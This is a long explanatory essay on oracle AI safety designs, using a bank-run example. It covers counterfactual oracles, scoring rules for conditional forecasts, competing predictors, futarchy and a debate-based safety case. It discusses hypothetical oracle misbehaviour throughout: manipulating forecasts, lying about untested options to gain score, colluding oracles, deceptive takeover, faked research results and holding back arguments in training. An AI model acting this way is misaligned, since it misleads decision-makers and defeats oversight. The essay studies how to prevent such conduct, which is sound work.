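If the draw hides one answer in 100, 10,000 questions yield about 100 scores, and the ministry loses about 100 answers it wanted. That will be enough scores to identify a bad oracle, but too few to measure a good one's accuracy precisely. Even if all 100 hidden answers were "40%", luck would typically move the number of runs by about five, so the developers couldn't tell whether the right figure was 40% or 45%.

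Scores for questions about Friday start to arrive within days, but the first score for a question with a five-year horizon takes five years. If the ministry asks 2,000 five-year questions a year, it will have asked all 10,000 by about the time it sees the first score, and it will wait another five years for the last. Hiding half the answers would give it 5,000 scores. The design removes the reward for influencing the outcome, but the first score would still take five years.

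The wait could be much longer under the rules of a competition Armstrong ran in 2019 for good questions to ask an oracle. The announcement, *Contest*, says developers should ask an oracle nothing more until they have rewarded its last answer, so that it has no reason to influence later questions. A hidden five-year forecast would then keep the ministry from asking anything else for five years, and collecting 100 scores one at a time would take 500 years. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions under a single draw, with the scores added together. But if the ministry put all 10,000 questions under one draw, it would have a 99% chance of getting no scores.

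Developers would probably train the oracle on past events first and then use the hidden answers to correct it as the world changes, as a commenter suggests in *Problems with counterfactual oracles*. Another participant in that discussion worried that thousands of zero rewards for the answers people read would confuse the training. Developers can leave those cases out of the training.

### What a forecast of 40% means

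Suppose officials ask an oracle how likely an event is on Friday, and they read its answer, "40%". That forecast assumes nobody reads it, but the officials already have.

A forecast made as if nobody will read it is still useful. Officials learn from it that the danger is serious if no warning is given, which is a good reason to prepare a guarantee. If they issue the guarantee and no bank run follows, the forecast wasn't wrong. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves.

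The 40% forecast assumes that the ministry's officials don't see it, but they will still have heard the rumours and may guarantee the deposits anyway. Suppose they would do so half the time, and the chance of a run is 5% with a guarantee and 75% without, which averages to 40%. An official who took 40% as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate the actual risk of 75% by almost half.

The right figure to publish may not be 40% either. If savers react like the newspaper's readers, printing it lowers the chance of a run to 35.5%. That error is small, but the design doesn't limit it. In the discussion of the design's problems, one commenter noted that a forecast can become arbitrarily wrong once people read it. Another hoped that the side effects would be minor, since the oracle doesn't search for self-fulfilling forecasts. That hope seems reasonable if a few officials see the figure, but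 less so if it appears in the headlines.

### Variants for other kinds of system

Many AI systems learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, without rewards. Christiano asked whether a system like that could do the same job, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it could. Developers still hide some predictions at random. On those occasions they add a marker, *e*, to the record that the system sees. The system always predicts the next observation as if the record so far, *h*, ended with that marker. If *y* is the next observation, and *p* and *p*′ are any two predictions, the hiding works as long as

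P(*y* | *h*, *e*, *p*) = P(*y* | *h*, *e*, *p*′).

The condition is that what happens next doesn't depend on what the hidden prediction was. An official who peeked at the prediction and moved her savings would break this condition.

Armstrong also suggests comparing the oracle's predictions with and without the marker. If it gave 40% with the marker and 90% without, the ministry would know that savers react strongly to its predictions. But the 90% figure could cause a run, so officials would have to keep it secret.

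In Holtman's variant, the system plans with a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen instead of its answer. It works out which answer would score best in that model, then shows that answer to real people. The ministry therefore sees every answer, but the system has to predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen, and its data contain no cases where people saw one.

Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people read an answer to some other question, since an answer about house prices gives readers as little information about a bank run as a blank screen does. This could mislead the system if officials ask about a bank only when they are worried about it, because the days when they asked about house prices would then be calmer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's draw avoids this problem because it chooses at random which answers to hide, including on days when officials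 are worried.

### How influence can return

On the night of a rumoured run, the draw may hide the answer the ministry most wants, and officials will be tempted to rephrase the question and ask again. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the oracle would then learn from a case in which people had read its view, so it would again have a reason to influence them. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden for the same reason.

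A commenter on *Oracle paper* proposed that the oracle should assume all its later answers will stay hidden too. A reply objected that the oracle would then base every answer on a very unlikely world full of frustrated users. If an official asks three times and each answer has a one in 100 chance of being hidden, all three stay hidden once in a million cases. It would be more practical to make one random draw for each bank each week to decide whether to hide every answer about that bank, however officials phrase the question.

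Other people's oracles are harder to control. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own answer but that people will see the other's. Each therefore has to predict the other's answer, and they can settle only on a forecast that is accurate once people have heard it. The forecast's effect on the price, which the draw was meant to remove, therefore returns through the other oracle.

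The two companies could share one draw to decide when to hide their answers. A shared one-in-100 draw would hide both answers on one question in 100, whereas separate draws would hide both on only one in 10,000. This works only if everyone with a good oracle takes part.

The oracle could instead predict a world in which no oracles exist. Rubi and Johannes object that such a world may be too different from ours to be useful, and that nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict it, because developers can't create real examples of it. They also describe a compromise in which the oracle predicts what would happen if people heard from a much simpler forecaster instead. The ministry's oracle could, for example, predict what savers would do if they heard only how often banks of this kind have failed in the past.

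An unread answer may also be a sign that something else has gone wrong. Suppose the chance of a run is 40% on an ordinary night and 80% on a night when the ministry's computers fail and nobody can read anything. If the draw hides one answer in 100 and failures hide one in 400, a fifth of unread answers come from failures. The correct forecast of a run, given that nobody reads the answer, is then 48%. If the draw hides only one answer in 1,000, the correct forecast is 69%.

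Developers who train an oracle for this purpose can avoid the problem by scoring only the answers that the draw hid. The problem is harder to avoid with a general predictive model that is only told to assume that nobody will read its answer. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, note that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor. The model might therefore treat a takeover by a deceptive AI as the most likely reason that nobody reads the answer, and predict what happens after the takeover. They recommend that people commit in advance to obeying a truly random number generator, which makes an ignored answer much less strange. But the model might still assign some probability to someone having tampered with the generator. They are pessimistic about this approach, mainly because of other predictors, and would prefer a model to predict a world without powerful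 AI systems.

Finally, an oracle might manipulate people even if its reward gives it no reason to. Christiano raised this objection in the contest thread, where he wanted arguments about which models training will produce, not about which behaviour earns the most reward. A capable oracle might work out that some forecasts make themselves come true, even if nobody has ever rewarded it for one. It might also care about its total score over many questions, and so use today's answer to make tomorrow's questions easier, for example by causing a run on the bank that leaves no uncertainty about its future.

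The developers would catch an oracle that did this often by using the draw. But if it did so on only one question in 10,000, the draw would have a 1% chance of hiding that answer. Even if the draw did hide it, and the question had a five-year horizon, the developers would find out five years later.

### An oracle that can only pick from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list of answers that people have checked in advance, such as "run this week", "run later" and "no run". The oracle therefore can't give a persuasive argument or instructions that would help it escape human control.

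Developers score the answer once they know the outcome. If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the reward can be

*R* = (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of companies on the list and *r* is the rank of the one the oracle picked. The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

The oracle can still influence events. If it predicts a bank run this week and savers find out, they may start the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design for questions where hearing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. It suits asking which region will have the most rain next month, but not which of five banks will lose the most deposits, because naming a bank could lead savers to withdraw their money from it.

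Some answers, such as which research project to fund, have no obvious measure of success. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. People can judge this by any standard they like. A ministry could try this with small grants to local banks, but not with a guarantee for the whole country.

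A short list also limits how much the ministry can learn. Distinguishing 1,024 possible answers takes ten yes-or-no choices, and developers might try to get these choices safely by having two oracles make five each. This is safe if they can reward the first oracle before asking the second. Otherwise, both oracles will still be waiting for their rewards when people combine the halves, and they could gain by together producing a message that neither could have sent alone. With a five-year horizon, developers would have to wait five years between the halves to avoid this.

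### Adding a judge

In debate and amplification, people have to read what the AI systems produce. A counterfactual oracle works only if they don't. To combine them, developers have to decide who may read what:

| What the developers score against | Who reads the oracle's words | Who must not read them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The outcome | Only the scoring program | Everyone, until the outcome is known |
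| A person's own answer, with amplification | The person reads the answers to subquestions | The person must not read the answer to the main question |
| The outcome, after a debate | The judge | Savers, officials and anyone else who could affect the outcome |

Evan Hubinger proposed combining this kind of oracle with amplification in the 2019 contest. The oracle answers a question, and if the draw hides the answer, a person answers the same question with the oracle's help on subquestions. A program then rewards the oracle based on how close the two answers are. Wei Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the person can know the question without harm, as long as the oracle's answer doesn't affect the answer it is compared with.

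The developers no longer have to wait five years, because the person can answer tonight. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests asking for human feedback in perhaps one case in 100,000. With so few cases, the feedback can also come long after the decision, and a large group or even a whole democracy could provide it.

But the oracle now earns its reward for agreeing with people, so on the twenty-year question it would learn to predict what the ministry's economists would conclude. Such a prediction can still save a lot of work. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for using a counterfactual oracle were to ask it what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

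Hubinger's proposal also has a gap, because the person reads the answers to the subquestions. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might word those answers to make the person's conclusion easier to predict, even if the answers became less accurate. Christiano replied that an oracle that optimizes only its score on the current question has no incentive to do this, and that one that optimizes for anything beyond that would be a problem in any design.

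Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when the draw had also hidden the answers to all the subquestions. But if a question has five subquestions, and each of the six answers has a separate one-in-100 chance of being hidden, all six would be hidden once in a trillion cases. Wei Dai added that the person would then have to work alone through the whole tree of questions, possibly millions of them.

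In a debate, the judge has to read the arguments, so the ministry would have to hide them from everyone else. Suppose the judge hears Alice and Bob in a closed room and writes down a probability of a run by Friday. If the draw hides the result, the judge stays out of contact until Friday. The developers then compare the probability with what happened and reward the debater who moved it in the right direction. Savers never hear the debate, so neither debater can gain by frightening them.

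This could work for a forecast about Friday, but not for the twenty-year question, because no judge will stay in a closed room until 2046. For that question, the developers would again have to reward the debaters according to the judge's opinion.

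## Can an oracle compare policies when only one will be tried?

A minister choosing between a guarantee and an emergency loan for the bank needs to know what would follow from each. An oracle can answer with a conditional forecast for each option, which is a forecast of what will happen if the ministry takes it. For example, it might give the bank a 50% chance of surviving the year with a guarantee and a 25% chance with a loan.

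Asking for a forecast conditional on each option removes one source of self-fulfilling forecasts. Hudson points out that a forecast given only to a decision-maker affects the world through the decision-maker's response. A conditional forecast already assumes a particular response, though savers can still react to it if they hear it too. The options also have to be specific. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order. The forecast could still affect which dish they choose. "Guarantee the deposits" is also too vague if the ministry hasn't settled the fee or decided which debts to cover.

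If the ministry guarantees the deposits, nobody can ever score the forecast for the loan. Because the ministry uses the forecasts to choose a policy, the oracle can influence which forecast gets tested.

### A lie that nobody can catch

Suppose the ministry always takes the option with the better forecast, and the developers then score that forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome (scores closer to zero are better). Othman and Sandholm analysed this arrangement in 2010, and Hudson retells their example, whose probabilities are the same as those for the guarantee and the loan.

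If the oracle is honest, the ministry chooses the guarantee, and the oracle's expected score is

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the oracle says the guarantee has only a 20% chance of saving the bank, the ministry chooses the loan. The oracle's honest forecast for the loan then has an expected score of

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie improves the oracle's score and halves the bank's chance of survival. Nobody finds out that the 20% figure was false, because the ministry never tries the guarantee.

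The oracle favors the loan because its result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this bias if the ministry always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule scores all outcomes by the same formula, so developers don't have to specify which outcomes they want.

The preference for predictable results can lead to very bad advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, compare a policy that is certain to end badly with a better one that has several equally likely outcomes. With four such outcomes, an honest forecast for the better policy has an expected quadratic score of 0.25, while an honest forecast for the bad policy scores 1, the maximum.

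Rewarding the oracle for correcting other forecasters doesn't solve the problem either. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The existing forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert believes that solar's chance is really one-third and agrees with the forecast for wind. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, and the reward is zero because the expert didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

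Sometimes a later event shows how good both options were. *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a paper from July 2026, describes scoring a recommendation against an outside result, whether or not anyone follows it, provided the advice doesn't affect that result. Suppose the right choice depends only on whether the bank is solvent tonight, and an audit will establish that next month. The ministry could then score both the advice it took and the advice it rejected. But no audit can show what banking would have been like in 2046 under a policy nobody adopted.

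### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues' solution is to give every option some chance of being tried. The ministry looks at the forecasts, sets a probability for each option and lets a random draw decide. The developers then divide the oracle's score by the probability of the option that the draw picked. If the ministry takes option *a* with probability π(*a*), and *S*(*a*) is the expected score of the forecast for that option, its contribution to the total is

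π(*a*) × *S*(*a*)/π(*a*) = *S*(*a*).

The probability cancels, so the oracle's expected total score is the same as if the ministry had tried every option. In the bank example, honest answers have an expected score of −0.693 for the guarantee and −0.562 for the loan, a total of −1.255. Answering 20% for the guarantee lowers the total to −1.479, whichever option the ministry then favours.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked, and by giving the less likely ones more weight when they are marked.

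The ministry can set the probabilities after reading the forecasts, and can give its favourite option a probability as close to 100% as it likes. But no option can have a probability of zero, since an oracle has no reason to be accurate about an option that the ministry will never try. The ministry therefore has to be willing to take the worst option on the list occasionally. Hudson doubts that people can commit to that when the option is bad enough. They may also not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and the scoring depends on those probabilities.

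Rarely chosen options also produce few scores, just as a counterfactual oracle gets few scores when its answers are rarely hidden. If the loan has a 5% chance of being chosen each time, each of its scores counts twenty times as much, so a few lucky or unlucky banks could dominate the training.

### Paying for results

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the lottery by having the oracle recommend an option, which the ministry adopts. They reward the oracle in proportion to how well things turn out, as if it owned shares in the ministry's project. If a share pays 1 when the bank survives and 0 when it fails, it is worth 0.5 on average under the guarantee and 0.25 under the loan, so the oracle does best by recommending the guarantee.

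The ministry can also learn how good the oracle expects the result to be, by selling it shares at a rising price. Suppose the price of the next fraction of a share always equals the number of shares the oracle has already bought. Buying *x* shares then costs *x*²/2. If *m* is the value the oracle expects a share to have, its expected profit is

*mx* − *x*²/2,

which is greatest when *x* = *m*. Under the guarantee the oracle buys half a share and expects a profit of 0.125. Under the loan it would buy a quarter of a share and expect only about 0.031. So its purchase shows that it expects a 50% chance of survival, and it still has a reason to recommend the better policy.

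The ministry can't learn much more than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme that always rewards the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the result, but not about anything else in the forecast, such as how uncertain the result is. Suppose the ministry cares only about average cost. One policy will certainly cost €10 billion, and another has a 10% chance of costing €100 billion and otherwise costs nothing. Both cost €10 billion on average, so the oracle has a reason to report that figure but no reason to say which kind of policy it is recommending. Any extra reward for predicting the details would again favour policies whose details are easy to predict.

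A bigger difficulty is that the ministry has to say what it values. Whether one bank survives is easy to score, but the twenty-year question involves taxpayers' costs, lending, competition and the risk of another crisis, and someone has to combine these into one number. The ministry could wait and judge the result, but Hudson warns that outcomes can change what people value or their ability to report it honestly. An oracle rewarded according to ministers' satisfaction in 2046 would gain by recommending policies that make ministers easier to satisfy.

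The scheme also limits how the ministry can reward critics. When it consults several experts, none of them must be able to profit if the project fails. Otherwise, an expert who had bet against the guarantee could gain by persuading the ministry to adopt a bad project. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the ministry therefore can't generally pay experts based on how much their evidence changed its mind. They suggest paying for evidence based on how useful the ministry expected it to be before hearing it.

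### Two predictors in competition

In Hudson's solution, two predictors, here called Carol and Dan, each give a conditional forecast for every option. The ministry reads the forecasts and chooses an option. It doesn't have to choose at random or put a number on what it values. Once the outcome is known, the developers score both forecasts for the chosen option with an ordinary proper scoring rule, and each predictor's reward is its own score minus the other's.

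Carol can't change what Dan forecasts, so she does best if her forecast for the option the ministry chooses is honest. The loan's result is easier to predict than the guarantee's, but that gives her no reason to steer the ministry toward the loan, because it is easier for Dan to predict too. Moving from the guarantee to the loan raises both honest scores by 0.131, and subtracting Dan's score from hers removes the gain.

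The ministry also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then takes the option that looks best. This table shows what happens if the predictors are honest except where it says otherwise:

| What the predictors say | Ministry's choice | Carol's score | Dan's score | Carol's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are honest | Guarantee | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
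| Carol says 20% for the guarantee | Guarantee | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| Carol says 60% for the loan | Loan | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |
| Both say 20% for the guarantee | Loan | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |

Carol can't steer the ministry away from the guarantee on her own. If she understates its chances, the ministry believes Dan's more favorable forecast, chooses the guarantee, and so tests hers. If she exaggerates the loan's chances, the ministry tests the exaggeration. The ministry chooses badly only when both predictors understate the guarantee, and then either one can gain 0.223 by telling the truth. They also can't both profit from agreeing to lie, because their rewards always add up to zero.

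Hudson uses this idea to prove that, whenever neither predictor can gain by changing its forecasts, the ministry takes its best option and both forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

The forecasts for rejected options can still be wrong. In the example, Carol could give the loan any chance between about 8% and 50%, and Dan could not gain by exposing her. If she went below 8%, he could claim slightly more than 50%, get the ministry to choose the loan, and lose less from his exaggeration than she would from hers. The ministry can therefore rely on the scheme to identify the better option, but not to show how much worse the other one is.

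The ministry could get honest forecasts for more options by sometimes choosing at random. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the draw only has to include options the ministry would be willing to take. Hudson also considers a rule that always picks an option on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. In theory this makes the predictors honest about every option, but even slight errors in their forecasts would make the ministry's choice more or less arbitrary.

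The ministry might have many versions of the guarantee to compare, with different fees, limits and end dates. It can divide them into two equal groups, ask the oracle what would happen if the ministry went on to choose from each group, and repeat this with the better group until one version is left. With 1,024 versions, this takes ten comparisons.

### What the experiments tested

Hudson tried the scheme on small neural networks in an invented world with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker usually chose actions whose forecasts it preferred. Hudson deliberately trained the predictors so that they could learn from their influence on the decision-maker's choice.

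Without competition, the predictors got better at forecasting whichever action the decision-maker took, but their forecasts across all eight actions got worse after an early improvement. They had learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and its choices stopped improving. The false forecasts were self-reinforcing, because the worse a predictor's forecast for an action became, the more the predictor gained by steering the decision-maker away from it. With zero-sum scoring, both the forecasts and the choices kept improving.

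In the second experiment, competition trained predictors out of steering more effectively than removing the reward for it did, but only when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward. Hudson suspects that the differing forecasts led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions.

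These experiments show that training can produce the honest behaviour the theory predicts, at least in a very simple world. The results also held when Hudson changed the scoring rule and when the decision-maker used the average forecast. But two forecasts from one network differ much less than two companies' oracles might, and real policies have far more than eight possible outcomes.

### When one predictor knows more

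Hudson's proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. To see why this matters, suppose the bank's chance of survival is still 50% with the guarantee but 45% with the loan. Carol knows both figures. Dan is right about the guarantee but thinks the bank has only a 10% chance with the loan.

If Carol is honest, the ministry chooses the guarantee, and her reward is zero. If she tells a small lie and says 51% for the loan, the ministry chooses the loan, which Dan misunderstands. Her expected score is then −0.695 and Dan's is −1.094, so her expected reward, the difference, is about 0.40. Subtracting Dan's score no longer removes the benefit of steering, because the change of policy lowers his expected score much more than hers.

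Honest mistakes can also mislead the ministry. Suppose, under the original figures, that Dan believes the loan has a 55% chance when it really has 25%. The ministry believes the more favourable forecast and chooses the loan. Carol knows Dan is wrong but has no reason to prevent this, since she will beat him by 0.186. To change the decision, she would have to overstate the guarantee's chances, which would lower her score.

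The ministry could average the forecasts instead. Hudson proves that this works for two equally informed predictors if the ministry's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Averaging would correct Dan's mistake about the loan, because 25% and 55% average to 40%, which is below 50%. But it wouldn't stop Carol from steering the choice when Dan gives the loan 10%. She could honestly say 45% for the loan and falsely say 4% for the guarantee. The loan's average would then be 27.5%, just above the guarantee's 27%, so the ministry would choose the loan and never test her forecast for the guarantee.

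Two copies of one oracle have more equal knowledge than two different oracles would, but they also share mistakes. If both are wrong about the loan in the same way, each gets a reward of zero, and the ministry sees no disagreement that would reveal the error. Hudson leaves a proof for predictors with different information to future work.

### Prediction contests and debate

Like debate, Hudson's scheme rewards one of two systems at the other's expense. In debate a judge picks the winner, but Hudson's scheme scores predictions against the outcome, so Carol and Dan don't have to persuade anyone that they are right about the chosen policy. A forecast based on experience with thousands of banks can win even if the predictor can't explain it in steps a minister could follow.

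Debaters aren't rewarded for making the future predictable, so Alice has no reason to recommend the loan just because its result is easier to foresee. But if she can choose which policy to defend, she has a reason to pick one that sounds good to the judge. A guarantee with a simple story behind it might beat a better policy supported by many weak pieces of evidence.

Hudson's scheme needs an observed outcome to work, and the twenty-year question won't have one until 2046. Even then, the outcome will show whether Carol or Dan was closer only for the policy the ministry chose. Recursive forecasting could supply earlier rewards, but its last step would still need the 2046 outcome. Debate can produce a verdict tonight, but it would rest on the judge's opinion of the future.

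The delay is a problem for the other schemes too. If the ministry faced one such decision a year and gave the loan a 5% chance each time, it would wait twenty years on average for the draw to pick a loan and another twenty to see the result. Shares in the outcome would pay nothing until 2046, long after the developers had replaced the oracle.

The ministry could still use the two methods together. A full set of conditional forecasts might cover thousands of possible outcomes, too many for a minister to read. Debaters could argue about which outcomes should affect the decision, and the judge could check their claims about what the predictors had forecast. That would help the minister understand the forecasts, but it would not make them more accurate.

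### What follows a guarantee and what it causes

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead the ministry about which policy would work better. Governments tend to offer guarantees when banks are already in trouble, so rescues may be common after guarantees even if guarantees prevent some of them.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the bank is insolvent. The ministry will find out before it decides, but the oracle won't. Past behaviour suggests that the ministry will offer the guarantee 90% of the time if the bank is insolvent and 20% of the time if it is sound. The table gives the chance that the state will later have to rescue the bank:

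| | With the guarantee | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the bank is insolvent | 60% | 80% |
| If the bank is sound | 10% | 20% |
| Average effect of each policy | 25% | 38% |
| Forecast given that the ministry chooses it | 43% | 23% |

The guarantee makes a rescue less likely whether the bank is sound or insolvent. But if the ministry chooses the guarantee, the bank is probably insolvent, so the correct conditional forecast of a rescue is 43%. If the ministry doesn't, the bank is probably sound, and the correct forecast is 23%. A proper scoring rule rewards the oracle for reporting these figures. A minister who read them as the effects of the two policies would refuse the guarantee and make a rescue more likely.

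Statisticians write the conditional probability of *A* given *B* as P(*A*|*B*), and the probability of *A* if someone makes *B* happen as P(*A*|do(*B*)). The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin has at most a small effect.

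Dynomight criticizes conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if someone makes a certain decision and get their money back if the decision goes the other way. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to choose policies, which he calls futarchy. Anders_H had already argued in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, that these markets estimate the wrong kind of probability for making decisions.

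Letting the market's prices make the decision would keep ministers' private knowledge from affecting it, but the prices can still favour the worse option. Dynomight gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's heads. The organisers will flip the coin whose contract has the higher price, and that contract pays $1 for heads. They cancel bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but people will pay more for coin B's contract if they might learn which way it lands before the decision. If it always lands heads, they win, and if it always lands tails, the price collapses and they get their money back.

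When a user of the prediction website Manifold set up this market, the price of coin B soon reached about 90 cents. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the price was badly biased. In that experiment the organisers revealed the truth a day before the market closed, so the final prices were right. But Dynomight also described a version in which each day brings an equal small chance of closing the market and of revealing the truth about coin B. The truth then comes out before the decision half the time, and a fair price for coin B satisfies

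price = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × price),

which gives about 74 cents. On the same assumptions, coin B would be worth more than 60 cents even if its chance of always landing heads were only 43%. If the market closed before the truth came out, it would then choose a coin with a 43% chance of heads over one with 60%.

Dynomight also proves that no system of payouts can fix this while bets on rejected options are void. Two people may agree about everything that will happen if the market approves a policy but disagree about what would happen if the market rejects it. They expect the same payouts, so they will pay the same price, even though they disagree about the policy's effect.

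Hanson replies that the bias arises only if people set the prices, then new information arrives, and then someone decides. He recommends announcing the decision shortly before making it and letting people who know what the decision-makers know take part in the market. If the timing is uncertain, "wait" should be one of the options. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* goes further and calls the coin market an artificial case, comparable to gerrymandering in elections. The comparison seems to understate the problem in a banking crisis, where new information, such as an auditor's report, often arrives between the advice and the decision.

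(Markets run with real money have a further problem at long range. At 4% interest, 50 cents in a savings account grows to about $1.10 in twenty years, more than a contract that pays $1 could ever return. Traders would have little reason to correct a price of 50 cents that was too low unless the organisers paid interest on their stakes.)

To follow Hanson's advice, the ministry can tell the oracle everything the minister knows, ask for the forecasts last and decide immediately. In the example, an oracle that knew the bank was insolvent would give a 60% chance of a rescue with the guarantee and 80% without it, and the minister could safely compare those figures. Hudson's predictors would also avoid this error if both had all the relevant information and the ministry based its decision only on their forecasts.

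None of this corrects what the oracle learned from history. Ministers decided on past guarantees using private information that may not be in the record. The ministry's earlier search, which found that a rescue followed 5 of 12 similar guarantees, has the same weakness. A debater could point out that many of those banks were already failing, and the judge could check that, but it would be much harder to agree on how many of the five rescues the guarantees caused.

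Random choice solves this problem because it doesn't depend on how worried anyone is. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a decision-maker would otherwise accept, since randomly refusing a change usually does less harm than randomly making one. A regulator could try this with routine support for small banks. If it would otherwise approve 200 applications a year, it would get about ten random refusals to compare with the approvals, and the first twenty-year results would arrive in 2046.

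## When is it reasonable to act on an unchecked answer?

A minister who has to decide about the bank tonight will act on an unchecked forecast whether or not she uses the oracle. If she ignores it, she has to rely on her own guess about the savers, which nobody can check before Monday either. Doing nothing is also a decision, and she may not be able to undo it if the bank fails. She can ask how much harm a wrong answer would do, and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it.

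### Errors that someone can put right

These two considerations are central to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The setting here is a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for research. One copy of the model is an oracle that advises the staff and cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper. The danger is that the model might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

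The argument has four steps:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game about as well as they can.
2. Debaters who play that well rarely give wrong answers.
3. Further training keeps errors rare while the company uses the model.
4. Errors that rare cannot add up to a disaster.

The fourth step requires a low-stakes setting, which Christiano defined in 2021 as one where a few decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ is the most damage one decision can do, and *k* is the number of decisions the model makes before developers retrain it, then ρ × *k* must be small compared with everything at stake.

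Suppose a regulator uses an oracle to recommend small loans to local banks, and a bad loan costs at most €100,000 before officials call it in. If developers retrain the oracle after every 50 recommendations, a new fault can cost at most €5 million before the first correction. No retraining schedule would make a national bank guarantee a low-stakes decision, because developers can't retrain more often than after every decision, and a single guarantee can put hundreds of billions of euros at risk, as it did in Ireland.

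Developers retrain the model by holding debates about everything it does, on questions such as "is this answer true?", and rewarding it according to the verdicts. They need to do this because a model that behaved well in training may behave differently in use, perhaps because the questions have changed or because it was only pretending to behave well. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the third and fourth steps fail when the stakes are high. One error may then cause a disaster before retraining can prevent it.

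A further problem with forecasts is that the retraining uses verdicts, not outcomes, so it can stop a model from drifting away from the judge's opinions but can't correct them. Buhl and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out value judgements and choosing a subject where they expect people to have less systematic bias. The ministry can't do the same with a question about whether to rescue a bank.

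One idea for higher-stakes decisions is to debate several possible actions before taking any of them. Another is for a company to use a research paper only if it passes every one of several debates. If a false paper had a 10% chance of surviving each debate, and the debates were independent, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving three. But if the judges share a mistaken belief, three debates may give no more protection than one.

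Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One major gap is that nobody knows how to show that debaters aren't deliberately holding back good arguments during training. The oracle copy would also need its own safety case, because it could do harm by persuading the staff, misleading them or making them too dependent on it.

### One error in a thousand

If one in every 1,000 of an oracle's recommendations is wrong, officials who act on 10,000 reversible ones can expect to reverse about ten mistakes. At €100,000 each, the mistakes would cost €1 million. For one irreversible decision, the same error rate means a 0.1% chance of lasting harm. Most ministers would accept that risk, but the 0.1% figure applies only if developers measured the error rate on similar questions.

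Being 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 similar questions answered without an error. A regulator might eventually collect records of that many small loans. But the ministry's search found only 12 comparable guarantees, and even with no errors on those 12, the error rate could be as high as 22% at the same confidence level.

An average error rate also doesn't show which recommendations were wrong. If ten of the 10,000 recommendations were irreversible and the oracle got exactly those ten wrong, its error rate would still be one in 1,000. This could happen without bad intent, because rare decisions provide the least data to learn from. To guard against a model that deliberately errs when an error would do the most harm, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and then ask how many errors it would take to cause a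 disaster, which for the guarantee is one.

### Approving one step at a time

Developers could train an adviser without waiting for outcomes if a person judged each step in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit for an early step if good results follow later. It can therefore learn long plans that nobody understands, including plans that fake the results. With MONA, the reward for each step is

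reward = immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer gives it without seeing the consequences, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the reward.

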